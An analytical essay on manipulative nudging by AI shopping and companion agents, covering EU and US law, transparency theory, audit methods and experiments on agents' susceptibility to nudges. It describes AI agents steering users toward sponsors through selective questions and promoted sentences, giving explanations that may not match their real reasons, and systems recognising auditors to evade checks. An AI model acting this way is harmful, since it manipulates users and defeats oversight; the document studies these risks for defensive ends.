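The message is borderline because it contains so little. A regulator would have to show that a line about missing someone impairs a customer's judgement rather than merely catching his attention. The shop's trials would show that the message increases orders, but not how. The widower's €3,000 loss is the easiest part of his case, though the shop would point out that most customers who responded bought something small.

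Article 5 also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again if this distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. The guidelines exclude loneliness from this second ban, because anyone can be lonely whatever their circumstances, and treat it under the ban on manipulative techniques instead. The second ban might still cover the widower because of his age.

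The book recommendation is a much clearer case of manipulation under most philosophical definitions, but it almost certainly falls outside Article 5, because buying a mediocre novel for a few euros isn't significant harm. The Act also mentions harm to groups, so perhaps a regulator could add up the losses of a million readers, but that would be a bold reading. The ban covers only serious cases and leaves most everyday commercial steering to other laws.

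Companies that are victims of tampering have a partial defence. The preamble says it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion results from outside factors the company could not reasonably foresee or control. A company would struggle to argue that prompt injection is unforeseeable, because it is now well known.

### Enforcement and consumer law in late 2026

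The ban has applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, national authorities have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Several governments missed the deadline for appointing those authorities. Older laws can be quicker to use. In 2025 Italy's data-protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million for breaches that included inadequate age checks, without needing to decide whether the app was manipulative.

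The most useful law for the book is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It forbids traders to hide the commercial intent of what they say if this is likely to affect a purchase. A trader can break this rule without intending to mislead anyone or causing significant harm. The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, such as showing search results without disclosing payments for a higher ranking. Another is a kind of guilt trip, telling customers that the trader's job or livelihood is in danger unless they buy.

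The directive also comes close to the idea of a careless designer. If a practice is likely to affect only an identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this, authorities judge the practice by its effect on an average member of that group. A shop could therefore lose a case because it never checked who was responding to its messages, at least if the customers were mostly old and not just lonely.

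The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes companies liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm but not purely financial losses, so the widower could not use it to recover his €3,000.

The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns, addictive design and personalisation that exploits people's weaknesses. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The Act doesn't yet bind anyone, because the European Parliament and national governments have to agree on any proposal before it becomes law.

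American consumer law has no specific ban on manipulative AI, but its general rules are broad. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices without proving an intention to deceive. These include omissions likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the purchase, such as a hidden payment for a book recommendation. The commission can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Small losses to many people can count as substantial, so this test may reach some cases that Article 5 leaves out. The shop would argue that the widower could reasonably have avoided any injury by ignoring the message.

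Injured people in the United States have also brought their own lawsuits, and Hilbert describes several legal routes they have taken. In K.G.M. v. Meta, a case about social media, the judge held that a law shielding platforms from liability for what users post did not protect the platforms' design choices. A jury then found that Meta and Google had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". In Garcia v. Character Technologies, which followed the suicide of a 14-year-old user, the judge allowed claims that treated the chatbot as a product to proceed, and declined to hold at that stage that its output was speech. Other plaintiffs have relied on agency law, under which a company can be liable for what its agent does within the agent's assigned job. Hilbert thinks agency law works well against the company that deploys an AI system but may not apply to the company that trained it.

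## Transparency: whether people can see the steering

Consumer law can require a shopping agent to reveal that a publisher paid for a recommendation, but the reader may want to know more than that. The company behind the agent could disclose four things:

- that it nudges people at all ("we sometimes arrange results to encourage purchases")
- that it is nudging this choice ("we picked the order of these five books to influence you")
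- how the nudge works ("people tend to choose the first book they see")
- whose interest it serves ("the first book's publisher pays us").

A person can know one of these things without knowing the others. A reader who knows that the publisher pays may not know that the agent also described the other four books flatly. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024), a review of experiments on disclosure, cites a list of nine things that disclosure messages have revealed. Michaelsen suggests that people need to know at least two of these to guard against manipulation: that a nudge is present, and what it is meant to get them to do.

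### Knowing the technique and spotting the instance

In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) imagines a government campaign against obesity that splices pictures of happy carrot-eaters, too brief to notice, into a television programme watched by people with poor diets. Suppose that such images work and that the government announces it will use them. People then know what kind of technique the government uses, which Bovens calls type interference transparency. They still lack token interference transparency, because they cannot tell when an image appears. They therefore cannot check whether an image promotes healthy eating or, for example, the government's re-election.

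A cafeteria counter is different because a watchful customer can see that the carrots come first and work out why. Bovens requires only that any watchful person could identify the intention behind each nudge and alert others, so the cafeteria doesn't need a sign explaining the order. He would not accept leaving the checking to experts who monitor broadcasts with special equipment, because he thinks people who dislike being nudged should be able to check for themselves.

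Bovens doesn't ask for a sign telling customers about the nudge, because he thinks nudges "work best in the dark". Someone buying a new car will often add an expensive radio, but would never pay as much for the same radio a day later. Once somebody points this out, the buyer usually tries to be more consistent. Bovens expects that customers who learn why the carrots come first may similarly correct for the effect of the order.

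Philosophers disagree about whether people have to notice a nudge to resist it. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff think they do, while De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue that they don't. A customer who came in for soup will probably buy soup whichever food comes first, even without noticing the order. But she is protected because she has already decided what she wants. People often ask an agent for help because they are undecided, so they lack this protection.

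### The publicity principle

Thaler and Sunstein's safeguard is the publicity principle, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. It forbids a government to adopt any policy that it could not or would not defend in public. They argue that exposure of such a policy would be embarrassing, and that a government with a policy it can't defend treats its citizens as tools. They recommend the principle to companies too.

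*Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (Hansen and Jespersen, 2013) argues that the principle is too weak, because a government could be openly paternalistic and happy to defend it. Thaler and Sunstein reject subliminal advertising even if the government announces it, because it is "invisible and thus impossible to monitor". Hansen and Jespersen reply that this reason would also rule out smaller plates in a cafeteria and the stripes on Chicago's Lake Shore Drive, which make drivers feel that they are speeding up before a dangerous curve. Thaler and Sunstein present those stripes as a good nudge.

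Hansen and Jespersen call a nudge transparent if the people it affects could reasonably be expected to work out its aim and method from the nudge itself. They combine this with a distinction between nudges that engage reflective thinking and those that change automatic behaviour without it.

| | Engages reflection | Works without reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | "Look right" painted on a London street | Relaxing music as passengers board a plane |
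| Not transparent | Wording a treatment's risks to favour one choice | Smaller plates, the Lake Shore Drive stripes |

They think the charge of underhanded manipulation is justified only for nudges in the bottom row, which aren't transparent. Defaults appear in both rows, so the grid doesn't sort nudges by technique. Setting a printer to double-sided by default is transparent because people soon find text on the back of the page. Presumed consent to organ donation is not, because few people think about the default. By the same reasoning, automatic enrolment in a pension would be more transparent if the deduction appeared on every payslip.

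Hansen and Jespersen also think Bovens exaggerates how much nudges depend on people being unaware of them. A sticker beside a light switch works only on people who see it and understand what it is for.

### Experiments on disclosed nudges

*Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a default still influences people who are told about it. More than 750 Carnegie Mellon University alumni and New York Times readers filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a form that tells doctors how to treat someone who is too ill to decide. It covered five treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube. The researchers had already ticked the answers favouring comfort on half the forms and those favouring prolonging life on the other half. Some people learned about the defaults before they started and others only after finishing. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing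 ticked.

| Form | Chose comfort when comfort was ticked | Chose comfort when prolonging life was ticked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, no warning | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| First form, after a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| Blank second form, told in between | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

The warning seems to have weakened the default's effect without removing it. With the warning, the effect was statistically significant when averaged across the five treatments, but dialysis was the only individual treatment with a significant effect. Neither the default nor the warning changed people's answers to a general question about their goals, and about 80% of each group chose comfort. People apparently had firm views about their goals and weaker ones about feeding tubes.

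Some of the seven-point drop in the gap may come from removing a false impression rather than from people resisting the nudge. People who got no warning could have taken the ticked boxes as medical advice. Those who read the warning had no reason to, because it explained that other participants had received forms with the opposite boxes ticked.

Later experiments mostly found no drop. In 2018 Hendrik Bruns and others used a default to encourage people to give €8 of a €10 fee to climate protection. Telling participants that the default might influence them, telling them its purpose, or doing both made no significant difference. Michaelsen praises this experiment for its fairly high stakes, since most others involve hypothetical choices or a few cents.

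Michaelsen lists a few exceptions. In one experiment, disclosure reduced the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62% to 50%. In an imaginary flat purchase, disclosure made people less likely to accept default luxury features, but had no such effect on green ones. It also weakened the effect of a message that used other people's choices to promote the riskier of two lotteries. He suspects that disclosure matters most when a nudge goes against what people value. The luxury features and perhaps the lottery fit this idea, but that is very little evidence.

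*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 on a scale much like Cohen's *d*. This advantage is doubtful, because two corrections for publication bias reduced it to about zero, although a third raised it to 0.40. In the studies that also had a group with no nudge, disclosure made no detectable difference. Defaults accounted for 88% of the results, and only two of the studies took place outside a laboratory or an online survey. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that a short notice doesn't stop a low-stakes default from working, but little evidence about other cases.

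### Why a surviving effect doesn't show respect

If a nudge works just as well after disclosure, people may simply not have taken the message in, so the result doesn't show that they don't mind the nudge. In several studies that Michaelsen reviews, about half of participants or fewer correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the disclosure's content. In another pair of studies, about a third of people noticed a preselected option without help, and just under 60% did when a message pointed it out.

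People may also understand the message but be unable to act on it. Someone who knows that two lines in an optical illusion are the same length still sees one as longer. Similarly, an employee can know that a default is affecting her without knowing what she would have chosen without it, so she can't tell how much to correct for it.

Disclosure can also be a nudge. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) reports that people complied more with a digital default when whoever set it volunteered its purpose. Candour may have earned their trust, and a company with bad intentions could use candour to win trust too. Some experimental messages also told people that by going along with the default "you guarantee that we will be able to accomplish our research objectives". The participants came from online panels where researchers approve their work and pay, so some may have treated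 the message as an instruction.

Some people go along with a disclosed nudge because they agree with it. To identify them, researchers would have to check that people understood the disclosure, make it easy to choose differently, and ask later whether they were satisfied with the result.

### What changes with an agent

Bovens's watchful customer can inspect the counter, and if the cafeteria moves the chips to the front, hundreds of people see the same change and can talk about it. An agent's user sees a list made only for her. If it begins with an expensive book, she can't tell whether everybody got that book, whether it suits her taste, or whether the agent has learned that she rarely looks at the second item. Comparing her list with another user's would not settle this, because the other user asked for something else.

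She also can't see what the agent left out. An empty space on a shop shelf suggests that something is missing, but a list of three books looks complete whether the agent rejected a fourth because it was dull or because it paid no commission.

Labels are also less informative in a conversation than on a search page, where "Sponsored" separates an advertisement from the other results. A single paragraph from an agent may contain an honest answer about the plague in Venice, paid praise for one book, and a caveat about a rival book that the agent would not otherwise have mentioned. In the book-shopping experiment, the labels marked only the sponsored books, not the sentences that promoted them, and most readers who saw the labels still chose a sponsored book.

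Asking the agent why it recommended the book may not reveal the actual reason. Separate software may have ranked the books before the language model saw them, and the model may then write a plausible reason without any information about how they were ranked. If the agent says "I chose this because you like Italian history," the book could match that interest even though it was recommended for another reason. Jenkins and colleagues argue that explanations can support oversight only if they accurately describe what the system did. They also warn that an agent's confident account of its actions may encourage people to trust it too readily.

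It would help to keep a log of which books the search returned, which the agent dropped, and whether the ranking software had access to commission data. But such a log would also record what the user asked, which for a medical agent may include intimate details. Jenkins and colleagues suggest keeping records in layers, with different people allowed to see different parts, so that an investigator could check for commissions without reading about someone's illness.

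### Detecting steering from outside

An outsider can test for steering without seeing any logs by sending an agent many requests that are identical except for one feature. Suppose an auditor suspects that a shopping agent recommends more expensive products to people who seem to have spare money. She repeatedly asks it for a coffee machine under $200 that makes two cups at a time, adding "I've just had a bonus" to half the requests and "I've just had a haircut" to the other half. The haircut sentence serves as a control, because any extra sentence might change the answer a little.

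She sends 1,000 requests from new accounts and decides at random which sentence each one gets. Without randomisation, she might send all the bonus requests in the morning and mistake a sale that ended at noon for steering. She then counts how often the first recommendation costs more than $170:

- with the bonus, 150 times out of 500, or 30%
- with the haircut, 100 times out of 500, or 20%.

The gap is 10 percentage points. Answers from a language model vary by chance, so she also works out a 95% margin of error:

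1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 500 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 500) ≈ 0.053

The true gap is probably between about 5 and 15 points. With the same percentages but only 50 requests of each kind, the range would be about −7 to 27, and she couldn't tell whether there was a gap at all. A single user who asks twice has too few requests to detect such steering.

The audit shows that mentioning a bonus changes the recommendation, but not why. The agent may have reasonably inferred that someone with a bonus wants a better machine. To find out whether commissions matter, the auditor needs a seller willing to switch its commission on and off on randomly chosen days while she keeps the requests the same. If the seller's machine comes first more often on the days it pays, the commission is raising its ranking. Salvi and colleagues used the same kind of randomisation to pick the sponsored titles in the book experiment. Collecting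 hundreds of lists also lets the auditor identify machines that never appear, which no individual user could do.

New accounts have no history, so this kind of audit misses steering that depends on months of data about a person. Real users could contribute their conversations, but that brings back the privacy problem. A company could also recognise the auditor's accounts and treat them better than it treats its customers, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests.

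### Would the author be willing to reveal it?

The publicity principle can also serve as a moral test for a single influence, which is suspect if its author would be unwilling to reveal it to the person affected. A bookshop would willingly tell a customer that it recommended a history of Venice because she asked about the plague, but it would be reluctant to tell her that it criticised the other four books because their publishers hadn't paid. The test is useful because it doesn't depend on a definition of manipulation, and an agent's designers can apply it before anyone is harmed.

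AI developers have adopted similar ideas. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, treats unwillingness to disclose an influence as a sign that something has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out the "intended behavior" of the company's models, forbids them from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. The revised version, which OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), lists human agency, honesty and transparency among its values.

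Such documents describe what the AI companies are aiming for, which is closer to Bovens's transparency about types than to a way of checking a particular answer. Models can also behave differently from what the companies intend. In the book experiment, models from both companies promoted sponsored books when instructed to. The 2025 *Model Spec* also aims to make models useful to both users and developers, including companies that build products on them, but a bookshop and its customer may want different things from the same assistant.

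The test sometimes flags harmless influence. A friend might recommend a novel because he thinks it will help someone through her divorce, and prefer not to tell her so. He is being tactful, and she would probably be touched to find out. It helps to ask a second question, whether the person would object if she knew. That question also identifies objectionable influence that those responsible would readily admit to. A company whose competitors all sell their recommendations may be willing to admit that it does the same, and its customers may still resent it.

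The test fails more seriously with open pressure. A companion chatbot that begs its user not to log off hides nothing. The company could add a notice explaining that the chatbot uses guilt to keep people talking. The user would then know what the technique is, when it is being used and whose interest it serves, but might still find it hard to leave. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design framework for AI in virtual and augmented reality, proposes transparency as the remedy for trickery and a workable way to refuse or withdraw as the remedy for pressure. For the chatbot, that could mean a setting that stops the pleas for good, or a rule that the conversation ends the first time the user says goodbye.

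## When the agent makes the choice and is itself nudged

Someone who tends to buy whatever comes first on a list could let an agent compare products for her. The agent then makes the choice itself, so it isn't nudging her towards a product. She may still have to approve the purchase, as with Amazon's Buy for Me.

### Approving a finished choice

When the agent asks a user to approve its pick, the pick works like a default for which product she gets, because getting a different one takes more effort. Approving the pick takes one click. To get something else, she has to reject it, work out what to ask for and wait for another search, and she may not have seen any alternative that would make this seem worthwhile. The pick is not quite a default, since she buys nothing if she does nothing, but it becomes one if the order goes through unless she cancels it.

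A game that Callaway and colleagues used in 2023 to study nudges gives some idea of how people respond to a choice already made for them. Players pick one of several baskets that hold different kinds of prize. Each kind is worth a stated number of points, but players have to pay to see how many prizes of that kind a basket contains. Some rounds open with an offer of one basket, which the player can accept or decline. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) reports that people ended up with that basket in 88% of these rounds, compared with 51% when the game didn't offer it.

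The offered basket was the one with the most prizes in total, which is often a good choice, and the offer raised people's average score from 161 points to 175. But *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) reports that in an earlier version of the study, people accepted the offer about equally often whether or not it was the best basket, so their approval did little to catch bad offers.

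### How a correct recommendation can leave a shopper worse off

Guo and colleagues generously assume that approval works perfectly, so that a shopper buys the agent's pick whenever it is worth its price to her. Under that assumption, delegation solves a problem that assistance can create.

In a three-product model from November 2026, a shop sells A, the best product, and C, the worst. An outside seller offers B, which only an AI system can easily find. When a shopper compares two products herself, she focuses on price or quality, whichever differs more in proportion, and gives the other too little weight.

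The numbers below are invented but follow the model's rules of choice. A is worth $200 to the shopper, B $160 and C $100. When price stands out, she counts only 60% of any difference in quality.

1. Without AI, she sees A at $100 and C at $45. Price stands out, because A costs more than twice as much as C and is worth exactly twice as much. A is worth $100 more to her, which she counts as $60. That is still more than the extra $55 it costs, so she buys A and comes out $100 ahead.
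2. An assistant now gives her access to B, which costs $65. The new competition brings A's price down to $95.
3. The assistant recommends A and B, which really are the two best products for her, and ranks A first.
4. Price stands out again. A is worth $40 more than B, which she counts as $24. That is less than the extra $30 it costs, so she buys B.
5. B leaves her $95 ahead, $5 less than her original purchase did. A at its new price would have left her $105 ahead.

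A's higher price looked reasonable next to C and excessive next to B. If she had delegated the choice, she would not have made that comparison. Shoppers as a group still gain from the assistant when the shop sells A and C, because those who keep buying either product pay less and some who used to buy C move up to B.

Delegation can also leave shoppers worse off once sellers react to it. People who undervalue quality are reluctant to pay for it, which holds prices down. An agent gives quality its full weight, so A's seller may be able to charge more, and the shoppers who keep buying A then lose. The more shoppers undervalue quality, the less they gain by delegating, because their mistake had kept prices lower for the same products. The platform prefers delegation to other AI designs wherever the model allows a comparison, but delegation can leave shoppers worse off than having no AI.

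### Steering through the agent's questions

The agent in this model already knows how much each shopper values quality. A real agent often has to ask, and its choice of question can favour a sponsor even if the software that picks the product doesn't know who the sponsor is. Li (2026) tested this in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* with simulated shoppers, programs with fixed preferences that each answered one question truthfully.

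In one example, a pair of headphones scores 9 out of 10 on one feature and 4 for comfort. A second pair scores 4 on that feature and 10 for comfort, and both score 6 for battery life. The agent asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares mostly about the feature the agent left out, a little about comfort and even less about battery life will truthfully answer "comfort". The agent then recommends the second pair, although the first would suit her much better. A shopper who cares most about comfort gives the same answer and gets the right pair.

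Li ran 40 cases with three kinds of question. With neutral questions, the software chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases. The figure was still 40% when the questioning model was told that the platform would benefit from the sale but that it should remain helpful. It rose to 70% when the model was told to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's. The targeted questions made the result worse for the shopper in 12 cases and better in none.

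The main test had no human participants, and Li invented the preferences, so 70% is not an estimate of what real customers would buy. All the cases also followed one template, whereas a real shopper could reply that she cares more about sound than about either feature in the question. The experiment is more useful for showing where to look for steering. The increase was just as large when a fixed statistical rule replaced the language model that made the recommendation, so the problem lay in the question rather than in how the software interpreted the answer.

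This kind of steering could get past an auditor who checks only whether the recommendation fits what the shopper said. A language model acting as judge rated the recommendation as fitting in all 20 targeted conversations it reviewed, including five in which the software had made a clearly poor choice. The judge did flag, in all 20, that the question had missed the main trade-off.

### Fourteen models play the basket game

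Even an agent that asks fair questions has to read web pages that other people designed. To find out how agents respond to choice architecture, Cherep and colleagues had 14 language models play a text version of the basket game and compared them with the earlier human players. They used four kinds of nudge:

- A default offered one basket at the start.
- A suggestion pointed out a basket, either before or after the player's first choice, and revealed one of its high quantities for free.
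- Highlighting cut the cost of looking at one randomly chosen kind of prize from three points to one.
- An "optimal" nudge revealed six quantities in advance, three of them selected using a model of human decision-making to help the player as much as possible.

Highlighting lowers a price, and two of the other nudges supply information, so even a perfectly rational player would respond to these three. Comparing a model's responses with people's helps show whether the model responded too much.

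| Behaviour | People | Models that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Took the default basket | 88% | 99–100% for six models |
| Took an early suggestion | 35% | Significantly more for at least eight models |
| Took a late suggestion | 25% | 42–77% for many, but 13% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7% for o3 Mini |
| Looked first at the highlighted prize when another was worth more | 57% | 83–100% for eight models |

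GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people on any of these measures. With the optimal nudge, people averaged 175 points, compared with 163 when the game revealed quantities at random. Most models improved too, but GPT-4o Mini stayed between 130 and 138, below the 150 it could have earned by picking baskets at random.

Going along with a nudge wasn't always a mistake. Models that took nearly every default earned at least as much as people did, because the default was usually good. But the suggested baskets were random, and most models scored between 137 and 166 with them, while people scored above 170. A model that accepts almost anything will do well on a helpful website and badly on one designed to sell it something.

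GPT-5 took the default 99% of the time when set to minimal reasoning, but at the medium setting, which let it reason for longer before acting, it took the default less often than people did. The medium setting cost over 100 times as much in the default rounds, so a company that runs a cheap agent for millions of small purchases may not want to pay for it.

All 14 models are now old. The newest came out in 2025, and some of the most easily steered, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, date from 2024. The game is also very different from ordinary shopping. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more realistic environment for testing agents' consumer choices, and the later basket study cites it as evidence that such effects can be large there too. Cherep and colleagues also describe a project in which small, plausible edits to images shifted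 the choices of people and of models that accept images.

### Agents in a grocery shop

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, September 2026) tested newer models on a task closer to everyday shopping. In the study, 3,600 agents each used a web browser to buy six groceries from a simulated shop, choosing between two products each time. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A third saw a plain page, a third found one product already selected, and a third saw one product labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers switched reasoning off for half of each group and set it high for the other half.

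| Page | Chose the target product, no reasoning | Chose the target product, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 49% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

On average, reasoning weakened the default's effect and slightly strengthened the satisfaction label's, but the results varied widely between models. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product only 48% of the time, down from 84%, so the default had almost no effect on it.

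Halimeh and colleagues interpret the satisfaction result as greater susceptibility to social influence. A simpler explanation is that the agents chose sensibly. Their instructions said that the user was planning a meal for friends and told them to pick their preferred products, but didn't mention what anyone liked, so the agents had good reason to buy the tomatoes that customers rated most highly. The result would be more worrying if agents followed the label against a user's stated wishes, which the experiment didn't test. The preselected products are better evidence of a nudge, because a ticked box on a shop's website is a poor reason to prefer one carton of milk to another.

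### What a sentence is worth

How often an agent picks a product is a crude measure of influence, because it can't exceed 100%. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured influence in money instead. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price difference at that point is what the sentence was worth to the seller.

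When the prices were equal, GPT-4o always chose headphones described as a best-selling model with over 10,000 customers, and it nearly always chose headphones with an extra neutral sentence. Despite these similar rates, the sales claim was worth 12.9% of the price, or about $17 on a $130 pair, while the neutral sentence was worth only 2%.

| Sentence added to the headphones | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B | Jev |
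|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% | 2.0% |
| "#1 best-selling model", over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% | 15.4% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% | 0% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% | 0.3% |

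The line about nine out of ten buyers is the clearest nudge in the table, because the rival product's line stated the same fact as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". A perfectly rational shopper would ignore the difference in wording. Llama 3.3 70B ignored it, and so did Jev, a model that outputs a probability for each option instead of writing text. Claims about sales or experts could be real information, though a careful buyer would want to check them.

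The low-stock warning had almost no effect, although Claude Sonnet avoided products that carried it. On a coffee machine, the recommendation from audio experts had an effect of less than 2% on GPT-4o, but about 22% after the researchers changed the wording to suit the product. GPT-4o also favored whichever product came first, picking it in 56% of trials, and in about 65% when the sentences gave it little basis for choosing.

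These percentages depend partly on how sensitive a model is to price. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some promoted products at more than double the price, mainly because price barely affected its choices. Each category had only six pairs of products, and rewording the task moved some results by up to eight points, so the ranking of the sentences is more reliable than the exact figures. The main reference model, GPT-4o, is also old. Still, models differ enough that a seller who wants to influence a shopping agent first has to find out which model it uses.

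### Listings that became easier for machines to judge

Sellers may already be adapting to agents. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, studied over six million listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. They define a "mecha-nudge" as a change in presentation that systematically influences AI agents without making the choice materially harder for people. A seller might create one unintentionally by copying the style of successful competitors.

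They measured how much a listing's text reveals about what an agent will decide. First, GPT-5-mini read each listing and decided whether to select it or pass. The researchers balanced the sample so that half the decisions were "select", which meant that anyone guessing without the text could do no better than a coin toss. They then trained a smaller model to predict the decisions from the text. The unit of measurement is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. For a single listing, the formula is:

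information = log₂(probability given to the actual decision with the text / probability without it)

If the listing's text raises that probability from 50% to 80%, it contains about 0.68 bits. If it makes the decision certain, it contains one bit, which is the most possible on average.

Listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 averaged 0.645 bits out of a possible 1. Later listings averaged 0.143 bits more, which is about 40% of the largest possible increase. The probability that the predictor typically gave to the right answer rose from about 78% to 86%. This doesn't mean that agents became more likely to select the products, because a word such as "junk" also makes a decision more predictable by making rejection more likely.

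For comparison, people read old and new listings, made their own choices, and estimated how well someone else who saw the listing could predict those choices. For people, the information in the new listings changed by −0.015 bits (margin of error −0.044 to +0.014), which is not a detectable change. This counts against the idea that the listings had become clearer for everyone. But the comparison is rough, because the human figure relies on people's guesses about their own predictability, while the machine figure comes from a trained predictor.

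Frey and Ethayarajh also checked other explanations. Having a language model rewrite old listings added only 0.019 bits, so AI-assisted writing doesn't seem to account for the rise. Over the same years, they found no change in drug labels, which follow strict templates, or in Etsy's art and collectibles listings, where buyers may dislike signs of AI.

This doesn't prove that sellers were trying to influence agents. The data are a snapshot from November 2025, so the older listings had stayed online for about three years or more and may differ from those that disappeared. The products on sale may also have changed in ways the researchers' controls for price, ratings and reviews don't capture. The timing does fit adaptation to AI, because the measure jumped after ChatGPT's release, drifted down, and climbed again after ChatGPT became able to search live listings in late 2024.

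### What the user gains and risks by delegating

A user who delegates a purchase avoids her own mistakes in comparing products, such as giving too much weight to a price gap. She also doesn't see the shop's page, with its stock warnings and preselected extras. The warnings seem to have little effect on agents, at least in the one wording that Buecheler and colleagues tried. But preselected options still influence many agents, and the user won't be there to notice them.

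She also takes on new risks. A seller can test thousands of sentences on a copy of her agent for very little money, which would be impossible with her, and a sentence that works will probably also work on other customers' agents that use the same model. If a sales claim leads the agent to pay $17 too much for headphones, the order she approves looks just like an honest recommendation.

Firm limits may offer better protection than vague preferences. In Li's test, the software stayed within the shopper's budget in all 40 cases, even when targeted questions led it to the wrong product. Halimeh and colleagues suggest having agents check important purchases again against the user's stated criteria before buying, which would work only for criteria the user has stated. The approval screen could also show the runner-up and its price, so that the user can compare it with the agent's pick. But this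 would bring back the kind of side-by-side comparison that led the shopper in the three-product model to buy B.

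## Whether one system may steer millions of people for their own good

Whoever designs the approval screen has to decide whether customers see the runner-up, and either decision will help some people and harm others. Defenders of nudging think most choices are like this. Their argument is:

1. People always choose within some arrangement of the options.
2. Some arrangements leave people better off than others, as they themselves judge it.
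3. Anyone who dislikes the arrangement can opt out.
4. So whoever sets the arrangement should pick one that leaves people better off.

In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) extends this case to "Choice Engines", AI systems that help people make decisions and tailor that help to what each person cares about. He thinks they can respect people's autonomy while correcting for ignorance and bias. He concedes that self-interested or badly informed people might run them, and he wants legal safeguards.

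### Is some arrangement unavoidable?

Lichtenberg argues that nudging is permissible because it is inevitable, and nobody can have a duty to avoid what is inevitable. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the gap in this argument. On a crowded subway train, some bumping is inevitable, but a passenger who shoves his rival out of the door has a choice. Similarly, some book has to come first in a list, but it doesn't have to be the one whose publisher paid for that position.

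But the train example doesn't show that deliberate nudges are wrong. The shove is wrong because it harms the rival for the passenger's gain. If the passenger has to lean on somebody and takes care to avoid a woman with a broken arm, nobody would object. Similarly, Carolyn, the cafeteria director, can't be faulted for not staying out of it, since some arrangement is unavoidable, but whether she acted well still depends on where she steers people.

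Much of what an agent does is also avoidable. A list has to be in some order, but an agent doesn't have to send a message at three in the afternoon about walking.

In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Koralus (2025) doubts that choice architecture is inevitable in any interesting sense. Sunstein uses the term so broadly that it covers a full moon that puts people in a romantic mood. Koralus compares this to calling uncharted rainforest garden architecture and concluding that garden architecture is inevitable. He adds that people make many choices much the same way however the options are worded, and that experience can weaken some biases. Frequent traders, for example, are less prone to overvalue things just because they own them.

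Lichtenberg has a better argument that doesn't depend on what the term covers. If a public cafeteria refuses to nudge, PepsiCo and Hostess will still try to get Mountain Dew and Twinkies to the front of the vending machine. That is a good reason to counteract commercial nudges, but it is also a reason to restrict the companies.

An organisation can sometimes avoid setting a default by making everyone choose. Lichtenberg cites an online experiment in which 42% of people agreed to be organ donors when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when they had to choose. When a default is needed, the result suggests basing it on what people choose when asked. But an agent that asked about every setting would not be much help. Sunstein (2017) points out in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic* that many people would rather not choose, so making them choose overrides their wishes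 too.

### Better off by whose standard?

Hausman argues that behavioural economics undermines the standard that Thaler and Sunstein use to justify nudges. Their standard is that nudges should leave people better off "as judged by themselves", which requires people to have preferences that don't depend on the nudge. But one of the field's main findings is that people often form their preferences while choosing. A long-time vegetarian won't suddenly order steak, but her ranking of unfamiliar vegetarian dishes might change with who she is eating with or even the font on the menu.

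Suppose Nancy would be glad to have joined a pension plan if her employer nudged her towards it, and equally glad to have kept the money if it nudged her the other way. Her employer then can't use her approval to choose between the nudges. Defenders of nudging could appeal to what she would want if she reasoned perfectly. But that assumes there is a rational agent with settled preferences inside her, and the research gives reason to doubt that.

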